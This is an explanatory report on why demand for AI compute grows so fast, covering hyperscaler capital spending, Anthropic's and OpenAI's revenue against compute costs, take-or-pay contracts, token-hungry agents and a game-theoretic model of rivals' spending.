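# Why demand for AI compute grows so fast: the business incentives behind it

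## Who buys AI compute, who sells it and how much is being spent

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A few very large firms buy most of it. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025, and they plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Spending has kept rising even as chips have become faster and developers have learned to get more work out of each one. Much of the reason is who pays whom and who takes the loss if customers do not come.

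### What the buyers are paying for

The main equipment is the accelerator, a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University told Axios in *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* that AI production also needs high-speed networking, storage and power equipment. A data centre houses and cools all this equipment.

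AI developers, the companies that train their own leading models, use accelerators for training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the chips, often for months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers as it goes. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards, while the cost of inference grows with every request. Models read and write text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers usually bill business customers by the token.

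Companies that rent compute mostly pay by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. GPU-hours work less well for measuring a whole data centre, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, and Google's chips and Nvidia's are not interchangeable. Builders therefore measure a data centre's capacity by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power also often limits a site, since the grid connection caps the equipment that can run there, even if the owner replaces the chips.

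The two units convert into each other:

GPU-hours used in a year = (power for computing equipment ÷ power per accelerator) × 8,760 hours × utilisation

For a rough estimate of the finances of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) assumed an average of 2 GW of computing equipment in 2026, 60% utilisation (the share of available chip-hours that a company uses or sells), and half of the output sold to customers. If one accelerator, with its share of the server and network, draws roughly 2 kilowatts, 2 GW can run a million accelerators, which provide 8.76 billion GPU-hours a year. Anthropic would use about 5.3 billion of these hours, including about 2.6 billion sold to customers. On these assumptions, which are guesses, only 30% of the capacity that the company pays for earns revenue directly. Most of the other hours in use would go to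 training and research.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Anthropic's accounts are the easiest to follow, because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus reports $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of spending on compute for the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Of each dollar of revenue, about 48 cents went on compute, about 43 cents went on other operating costs such as salaries, and about 8 cents were operating profit, which totaled $974 million.

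That profit became a loss a quarter later, when Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion but its operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was much further from a profit in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI earned $13.07 billion that year and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, based on an audited statement made public by the reporter Ed Zitron. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. A developer that spends this much more than it earns depends on investors to pay its cloud bill.

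The 48 cents go next to a cloud company, a firm that owns computers and rents them out. Cloud companies rarely publish their profit on AI rentals alone, but Google Cloud as a whole kept 35.6% of its revenue as operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). At that margin, the cloud company keeps 17 cents and spends 31. It probably keeps less from a customer of Anthropic's size, which can bargain, and Google Cloud's margin also reflects office software and ordinary storage.

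Tully (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. If all 31 cents paid for the data centre, with nothing for electricity or staff, about 25 cents would go on equipment, which is therefore the most it could receive. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If Nvidia sold all of the equipment, it would keep nearly 19 cents and pass on about 6 to its suppliers, among them TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nineteen cents is an upper limit, but the chip maker may still keep more of the customer's dollar than the developer who served the customer.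 After all expenses and tax, Nvidia's net income in that quarter was $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

Each firm in the chain has promised to pay its suppliers before collecting the money from its customers. Anthropic made about 80% of its first-half revenue from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic must pay much of its own compute bill even if they do. Cloud companies have bought chips that they can pay off only through years of rental income, and if a customer fails they are left with ageing equipment. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, about thirteen times the cost of the goods it sold in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia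 Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). TSMC and the memory makers build factories years before they receive the orders that will fill them.

Cloud companies also buy equipment before customers pay to use it, so customers' payments today help to cover earlier purchases, and new equipment needs cash from elsewhere. Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is small beside the $210 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on long-lived assets in the same three months. Most of the $210 billion came from the companies' older businesses and from borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash in the quarter than their operations brought in.

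### Firms that buy from, sell to and compete with one another

The largest buyers of accelerators are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), which run very large data centres worldwide. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing. The other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, came from AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. These include the neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda that mainly rent out AI chips.

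Among the hyperscalers, Amazon and Oracle have concentrated on selling computing capacity to others (Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*), while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also supply their own AI laboratories. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, belongs in the second group because it develops AI models and has agreed to supply Anthropic, a competitor, with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

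Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, have invested in it, use its models and sell AI products that compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could put their own need for compute first and could learn about its business from what it orders. Suppliers that have invested in Anthropic have little formal control over it, because the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, has also agreed to notes of $42 billion that pay Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google installs Nvidia's newest systems in its cloud and also sells systems built on its own TPUs.

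These ties give hyperscalers another reason to buy chips. A hyperscaler that turns a customer away loses the rent and may also hurt a company it partly owns. If it serves the customer, it has less capacity left for its own models. Buying more chips eases both problems.

### On-demand, reserved and take-or-pay

Customers rent compute on terms that differ mainly in who pays for idle chips. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop when they like, but the hourly price is usually the highest, and chips may be unavailable when demand is high. Customers who reserve capacity book a set amount for a set period, often years, at a lower price. Some reservations allow early termination, such as a $1.25 billion-a-month contract between Anthropic and SpaceX that, according to Cape Fear Advisors, can end with 90 days' notice. A take-or-pay contract has no such exit, and the customer owes the money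 whether or not it uses the capacity.

A simple rule shows when the commitment is worth making:

break-even utilisation = committed price per hour ÷ on-demand price per hour

If an on-demand hour costs 100 and a take-or-pay hour costs 60, the customer saves money as long as it uses more than 60% of the hours it booked. At 40% use, each hour it uses costs 150. A developer that expects to run short of chips has good reason to sign a take-or-pay contract, especially when rents are rising, as they were in 2026.

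Anthropic buys compute under both short-term and multi-year contracts. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Under the multi-year contracts, it must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves their machines idle. These payments come due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), so a late data centre delays payment.

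Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing just to cover the coming year's commitments, before the company pays any staff.

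Suppliers want customers to sign contracts in advance because they can borrow against them. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the assets, and Anthropic's promise to pay lets them raise the money to build.

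### How much the companies spend

Capital spending (capex) is money that a company spends on long-lived assets and charges against profit over several years. Alphabet, for instance, expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion for 2025 in a report the following year. The 2024 total was about $250 billion, which follows from a comparison by the analyst Charles Fitzgerald. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, also collected the companies' plans for 2026, which rose during the year:

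| Company | Plan in January 2026 ($ billion) | Plan in October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Four companies together | about 640 | 720–740 |

The October total is slightly below July's because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion that year.

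Totals in the press often cover different companies. The four companies above do not include Oracle, SpaceX or any neocloud. Klein added Oracle and SpaceX to the four and found that these six listed companies were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion by the third quarter of 2026. Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in that quarter.

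AI developers have begun to build their own computing capacity. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the space and procures some of the chips and other equipment. Forlini put the rent for leased compute under the programme at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic says it wants to depend less on the cloud companies and to get capacity that they cannot supply. Klein expects Anthropic and OpenAI to become large direct buyers of data-centre equipment. Adding their commitments to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count some of the same spending twice, because much of the money Anthropic has committed to Google will pay for machines already included in Google's total.

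National statistics avoid that double counting. Klein calculated from the US accounts that business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% over 2009–2024. The measure includes every American firm's computers, even a law office's laptops, and excludes what the hyperscalers build abroad. It also includes imported chips, which the accounts subtract when calculating GDP, so the boom has added less to American output than the extra 1.2 points suggest. Business investment in software, by contrast, has grown at the same pace as before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

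## How compute turns into revenue for an AI developer

AI developers buy compute because they expect it to bring in revenue, and OpenAI has argued that it would have earned more with more compute. With extra capacity, a developer can serve more users without turning some away or slowing the service down. It can also sell uses that need more compute, such as writing a whole program instead of answering a question about one. Or it can use the capacity for research and training, then charge more for the better model that results or sell it to more people.

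For the capacity that serves customers, revenue is the product of four terms:

revenue = GPU-hours available × share spent on paying customers × tokens produced per GPU-hour × revenue per token

If a developer doubles its GPU-hours, its revenue doubles, as long as the other terms stay the same and customers want the extra tokens at the same price. Raising any of the other three terms increases revenue from the chips the developer already has.

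### OpenAI's compute and revenue

The best-known evidence comes from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer. She wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and gave figures for three years. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Year | Compute (GW) | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) |
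|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | more than 20 | about 10.5 |

Year-end annualised revenue overstates what a fast-growing company earned during the year, because it is based on the last and highest month. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The compute figures are also for the end of the year, so this revenue should be compared with average capacity over the year. If capacity grew steadily, OpenAI averaged about 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.25 GW in 2025. Its revenue per gigawatt was then about $9 billion in 2024 and $10.5 billion in 2025, so the rule of roughly $10 billion holds with either measure.

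OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly than its compute if compute means the amount of calculation its chips can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's gigawatts into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Newer chips do more per watt, so this number rose about seventeenfold between 2023 and 2025, from 103,000 to about 1.7 million, while electric power rose 9.5 times. Annualised revenue per H100-equivalent fell from about $19,000 to $11,500, partly because token prices were falling.

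### Does more compute cause more revenue?

Friar believes OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster in those years with more compute. The figures cannot show whether this is true, because there are only three of them and any two quantities that both triple every year keep the same ratio, whether or not they are connected.

Revenue growth could also drive compute growth. A company with rising sales can raise money and sign leases more easily, and Friar wrote that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". Friar describes the process as a flywheel in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments buy more compute. If that is right, compute and revenue each increase the other, and $10 billion is an average for the whole business, not the amount one more gigawatt would have earned.

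There is some direct evidence of a compute shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

The same analysis also gives evidence against a general shortage at the end of 2025. Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could by then have handled every token that all providers were processing, at least for short and medium-length requests to one large open model. Individual developers could still have run short, since other companies own many of those chips and developers need a large part of their own for research. Friar concedes that OpenAI's capacity sometimes exceeds its usage. In such periods, an extra data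 centre would not have raised revenue immediately.

### Anthropic's quarterly accounts

Anthropic's share-offering documents give revenue and compute costs for the same quarters, which allows a closer test. The table uses figures from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Tully, Rijo and 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. Where a source gives only a growth rate or a total for several quarters, the entry is calculated.

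| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute cost per dollar of revenue ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 0.58 |

Revenue does not rise in fixed proportion to compute. The ratio of compute costs to revenue (last column) fell by four fifths between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, as revenue grew about thirtyfold and compute costs about sixfold. Most of the revenue growth came from earning more on each dollar of compute. Better models, a larger share of chips serving customers and fuller use of those chips could all have contributed, but the totals do not show how much each did.

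Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue rose again in the third quarter of 2026, as its compute costs grew by about 75% and its revenue by 47%. About half of the quarter's compute bill was for expensive short-term capacity. A company with idle chips would have little reason to pay that premium, so this is the strongest sign in the accounts that Anthropic was short of compute. Compute costs contributed to the quarter's operating loss, but Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations.

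The return on extra compute still shrank, from more than $3 of additional revenue per additional dollar of compute between the first and second quarters to about $1.25 between the second and third. Higher prices for short-term capacity explain some of the difference, and some of the new compute may have gone into research that will pay off later.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had a weak period compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Nolan also reported that cheaper new model versions and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. A developer can therefore add chips and still sell less than it hoped if customers prefer another company's model.

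Anthropic's early history supports the view that compute has to come before revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) gives Epoch AI's figure of $433 million for the company's compute spending in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million. Anthropic therefore spent more than ten dollars on compute for each dollar it earned, and investors paid the difference. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. According to the same paper, its compute spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

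### How much of the compute earns money

Much of the compute a developer uses brings in no immediate revenue. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last months of the year.

Most of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget went to experiments rather than to the training runs that produced its released models. Many such experiments fail or never reach a product. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of that period, took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $400 million, or 8% of the budget. Epoch AI also found that final training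 runs are a small fraction of research compute at other developers.

Compute use shifted towards inference in 2025, when OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for inference. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic still spent more that year on compute for research and training ($4.1 billion) than for inference ($2.7 billion), on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI based these estimates on projections that the press reported in December 2025.

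Many AI users pay nothing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, 40% to 50% of it on free users.

At roughly 2 kilowatts per accelerator, as before, one gigawatt provides 4.38 billion GPU-hours a year, so revenue of $10 billion is about $2.30 per available GPU-hour. OpenAI uses only half of those hours for inference, and only about 55% of the inference hours serve paying customers, so just over a quarter of the total earns revenue. Those hours must earn about $8.30 each to bring the overall average to $2.30. A developer that moves an hour from research to paying customers can therefore earn much more than $2.30 from it, but doing so slows work on its next model. Buying more compute lets the developer serve more customers without slowing that work.

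Revenue per gigawatt also leaves out what the developer spends to earn it. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion, or nearly $17 billion per gigawatt of its average capacity that year. Sevilla and colleagues looked at the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the model's release.

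Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because some of the research will help later models and a strong model attracts customers and investors even if it never pays for itself. They say the choice of four months is partly arbitrary, since nobody can say exactly which research belongs to which model. Their main worry is how briefly a model stays competitive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, so OpenAI had little time to recover its costs before customers had a reason to leave.

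### How pricing affects use

How a developer charges determines how closely its revenue follows its compute. When a business pays by the token, the developer charges for the tokens the customer sends and, at a higher price, for the tokens the model writes. A developer that can produce more tokens therefore has more to sell, but customers have a reason to stop when another request is worth less than it costs.

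A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same however many requests they make, so they have no financial reason to choose a smaller model or keep a question short. If a plan costs $20 a month and an average request costs the developer two cents in compute, the developer breaks even at 1,000 requests a month. A subscriber who makes 200 requests costs the developer $4, and one who makes 5,000 costs it $100. The plan makes money only if there are enough light users to cover the cost of the heavy ones.

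Serving a subscriber can cost far more than the subscription price. Friar said that the most advanced users of OpenAI's products use seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). According to a TechSpot headline, a fully used $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000, seventy times the price. Hardly anyone uses a plan that much, but the few who do can wipe out the profit on many others.

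Developers therefore limit usage on their plans. In the example, a limit of 1,500 requests a month would cap the developer's loss on any subscriber at $10. Limits also ration chips when they are scarce and let the developer keep capacity free for customers who pay by the token. Subscribers who reach the limit can wait, buy a more expensive plan or pay for extra use.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026, and about 50 million of them paid for a subscription. OpenAI has begun to show advertisements to some users, which lets it earn money from compute it would otherwise give away. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could add between $2 billion and $15 billion of revenue a year without any growth in the number of users.

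Business customers have moved furthest towards metered billing, where the bill rises with use. OpenAI began with consumer subscriptions, then later sold workplace subscriptions and added usage-based charges. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses on metered billing. In the twelve months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 brought at least $10 million.

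Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year before. Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the ninefold increase applied to all of its earlier customers, they accounted for about three quarters of its revenue in the third quarter, and new customers for the rest. Heavier use by existing customers has therefore contributed more to Anthropic's growth than finding new ones.

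Developers that charge by usage have a stronger reason to buy compute than those that sell subscriptions. If Anthropic's business customers want more tokens than it can produce, each new GPU-hour brings in more revenue. A developer that sells only flat-rate plans earns nothing more when existing subscribers use the extra compute, although higher usage limits may help it keep them or attract others.

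### Why agents use so many tokens

Much of the recent growth in use comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again. A chatbot stops after each answer until a person replies, but an agent can work for hours without input from anyone, and one person can run several at once.

Agents also have to read their own work again. A language model does not remember earlier steps by itself, so the software sends it the whole record of the task each time: the instructions, everything the agent has written and the results it has received. If the instructions and files at the start contain C tokens, each step adds d tokens to the record and the agent takes n steps, the number of tokens it reads is:

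input tokens = n × C + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An agent rereads its accumulated context at each step, so the total number of tokens it uses grows faster than the number of steps. For example, an agent might start with 10,000 tokens and add 2,000 at each step, of which it writes 500 itself. After 50 steps, it has written 25,000 tokens and read 2.95 million. After 100 steps, it has read 10.9 million, nearly four times as many. A chat exchange with a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer uses 1,500 tokens, so the 50-step task uses about 2,000 times as many.

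The bill rises by a smaller factor because developers store the results of processing earlier text and usually charge much less when the model reads that text again. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the chat exchange costs just under two cents. With a 90% discount for text the model has already read, the agent's task costs about $2.60, or 150 times as much. An agent's software can also shorten the record by replacing older parts with a summary.

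Long records use up chip time as well. Before a model writes its first word, the chips must process the whole input, and for each word after that they must fetch the stored results for everything that came before. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced per second at the end of 2025, for three lengths of request:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
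|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (agent with a long record) | 500 million |

The same chips produce 40 times fewer output tokens with the longest requests than with the shortest. Epoch AI's estimate comes to about 21 million output tokens per chip per hour for general use and about half a million for an agent with a long record. At $4 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens cost about 20 cents for general use and nearly $8 for the agent. The estimate assumes that the chips process all of the input afresh, so the gap would be narrower for an agent that can reuse stored results from its previous step.

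Companies whose staff use agents heavily already consume far more tokens than they likely could through chat. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million each. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or about $75,000 over 250 working days. That budget would buy roughly 5 million output tokens a day from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the cheaper open model Kimi K2.6.

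Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens software engineers would need if all those who use AI daily used it as intensively as the staff of Meta and Apple. Assuming about 30 million engineers worldwide, nearly half of whom use AI every day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could have supplied that for short requests, but perhaps not for the long ones that agents make. The estimate is rough because Meta and Apple are among the heaviest users and many engineers work for companies that would not pay as much.

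AI developers also use their own agents heavily. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month, with that use valued at the prices outside customers pay (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Growth at that rate would multiply use about 4,000 times in a year, so it cannot last long. For now, this work takes up chips that OpenAI could otherwise use to serve customers.

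## Why competitors match one another's spending

Developers and cloud companies also buy compute because their rivals are buying it. A developer with less compute than its competitors may end up with a weaker model, and a cloud company that runs out of chips may lose customers to one that still has some. Each firm's budget therefore depends partly on what it expects the others to spend, and firms can end up spending more than they would without rivals.

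### What a lead is worth and how long it lasts

More training compute has tended to produce better models, though each improvement costs more than the one before. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, a study of AI growth and investment in renewable energy, write the relationship as

compute needed = capability^(1 + α)

where α is zero or more. If α is 1, a model that is 10% more capable needs 21% more compute, and one that is twice as capable needs four times as much.

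In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that adding compute to initial training still improved models, and that a growing share of the gains came from later steps, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more compute before it answers. They thought progress could slow before 2030 if data or energy ran short.

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. On the assumptions used earlier, the final run for GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI about $400 million in 2024. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, and if the cost of its largest run grew as fast, a run in late 2026 would cost $3.6 billion. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to its accounts. If half of that went to research and training, and the final run took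 the same 8% share of the research budget as GPT-4.5's, the run would cost about $1.6 billion. Both estimates are rough because they assume proportions from 2024 still hold.

A better model wins customers quickly because switching is easy. Software that sends requests to one developer's model can usually send them to another's after small changes, and many of Anthropic's business customers can leave with little or no notice. Suppose customers spend $15 billion a month on AI models, the best model wins its developer an extra 10% of that market, and the developer keeps half of the extra revenue after paying for inference. The lead is worth $750 million a month. If it lasts four months, it is worth $3 billion, enough to pay for a training run under most of the estimates above.

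Leads have seldom lasted much longer than that. Google arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own data centres. Anthropic then had a weaker third quarter, though Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth.

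Even a developer with no strong commercial rival would have to stay ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with the leading American models (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, customers have less reason to pay extra for a closed one.

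When rivals catch up faster, each lead is worth less, but a developer has to win leads more often. If rivals caught up in two months instead of four, each lead in the example would be worth $1.5 billion, and there would be twice as many to compete for in a year. A developer that stopped paying for new models would save the cost of the next training run but lose customers to whichever company trained the next model.

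### A contest for a fixed prize

A simple model shows how rivalry affects total spending. Suppose that n firms compete for a prize worth V, such as the money that AI customers will pay over several years, less all costs except compute. Each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total spending, so

profit = V × (own spending ÷ total spending) − own spending

Another dollar wins the firm a slightly larger share, but the gain shrinks as total spending grows. The firm does best if it keeps adding dollars until the last one brings back exactly a dollar:

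V × (rivals' spending ÷ total spending²) = 1

If the firms are equal and each spends s, a firm's rivals spend (n − 1) × s and the total is n × s. Solving for s gives

spending per firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

With a prize of $400 billion, the results are as follows.

| Firms | Spending per firm ($ billion) | Total spending ($ billion) | Profit per firm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
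| 1 | close to 0 | close to 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 25 |
| 10 | 36 | 360 | 4 |

A firm without rivals wins the whole prize by spending a token amount. As the number of rivals grows, each firm spends less, but total spending rises towards the value of the prize and profits almost disappear.

The firms would all be better off if they all spent less. If two firms each spent $50 billion instead of $100 billion, they would still split the prize equally, and each would make a profit of $150 billion. The table gives one firm's profit for each combination of spending.

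| | Rival spends $100 billion | Rival spends $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends $100 billion | $100 billion | $167 billion |
| Firm spends $50 billion | $83 billion | $150 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the firm makes more by spending $100 billion. The rival faces the same choice, so both spend $100 billion and both earn less than if they had both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) has a similar table, without numbers, for the hyperscalers. It calls the outcome where everyone builds "costly parity" and the one where everyone holds back "rational restraint", and notes that restraint would take trust and coordination.

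This model explains high spending better than it explains escalation. A firm's most profitable reply to a rival is

best reply = √(V × rival's spending) − rival's spending

If the rival spends $50 billion, the firm's best reply is to spend about $91 billion. If the rival raises its spending from $100 billion to $150 billion, the best reply falls slightly, to about $95 billion, because each dollar buys a smaller share. With a fixed prize, a firm would not keep matching its rival's increases for long. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined capital spending from about $250 billion in 2024 to a planned $720–740 billion in 2026. In the model, spending can rise this much if the firms have come to expect a much larger prize.

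### When spending makes the prize larger

AI companies have some reason to expect this, because better models create new uses. Agents that write whole programs have given businesses something to buy that earlier chatbots could not offer. Suppose that each dollar the firms spend adds a dollars to the prize, to which every firm's spending contributes:

prize = V + a × total spending

spending per firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ (n² × (1 − a))

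If a is 0.5, each dollar of spending adds 50 cents to the prize, and total spending doubles. Two firms spend $200 billion each, and four firms spend $150 billion each, or $600 billion altogether. Profits don't change, because the firms spend the entire increase in the prize on competing for it. A single firm would still spend almost nothing, since each dollar would bring back only 50 cents.

Spending rises steeply as a approaches 1. At 0.8, two firms spend $500 billion each. At 1 or more, every dollar pays for itself and the formula sets no limit, so firms would buy as much as the supply of chips, power and finance allowed. Much of the disagreement about AI spending is about the size of a. Today's budgets will seem reasonable to someone who expects the next generation of models to open up large new markets, but like a costly fight over market share to someone who expects customers to spend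 about the same whichever model they use.

The model also leaves out several things. For example, firms differ in skill, so the biggest spender may not have the best AI model, and they have to buy chips before they know the size of the prize.

### Why cloud companies fear building too little

The investor David Cahn made a similar argument about cloud companies in Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024). Cahn imagined a company that had no competitors and was certain AI would matter as much as the internet. It would take its time, waiting for some revenue, learning how new cooling systems performed and changing its data-centre designs as chips changed. Cahn concluded that the real disagreement is about how fast to spend, rather than whether AI justifies the spending.

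In Cahn's account, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could not delay spending because they were defending a cloud market worth about $250 billion. When Microsoft spent more, Amazon had a reason to do the same, and vice versa. The companies could justify each increase by pointing out that they had plenty of money. Land, power and labour were scarce, so a company that delayed might also lose them to a rival. Smaller companies felt more pressure to act because they might never get another chance.

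Cahn added that overbuilding could be a rational defence, because heavy spending can keep out companies that would not survive large write-offs. The owners of the data centres bear the cost, while start-ups that rent from them benefit from lower prices.

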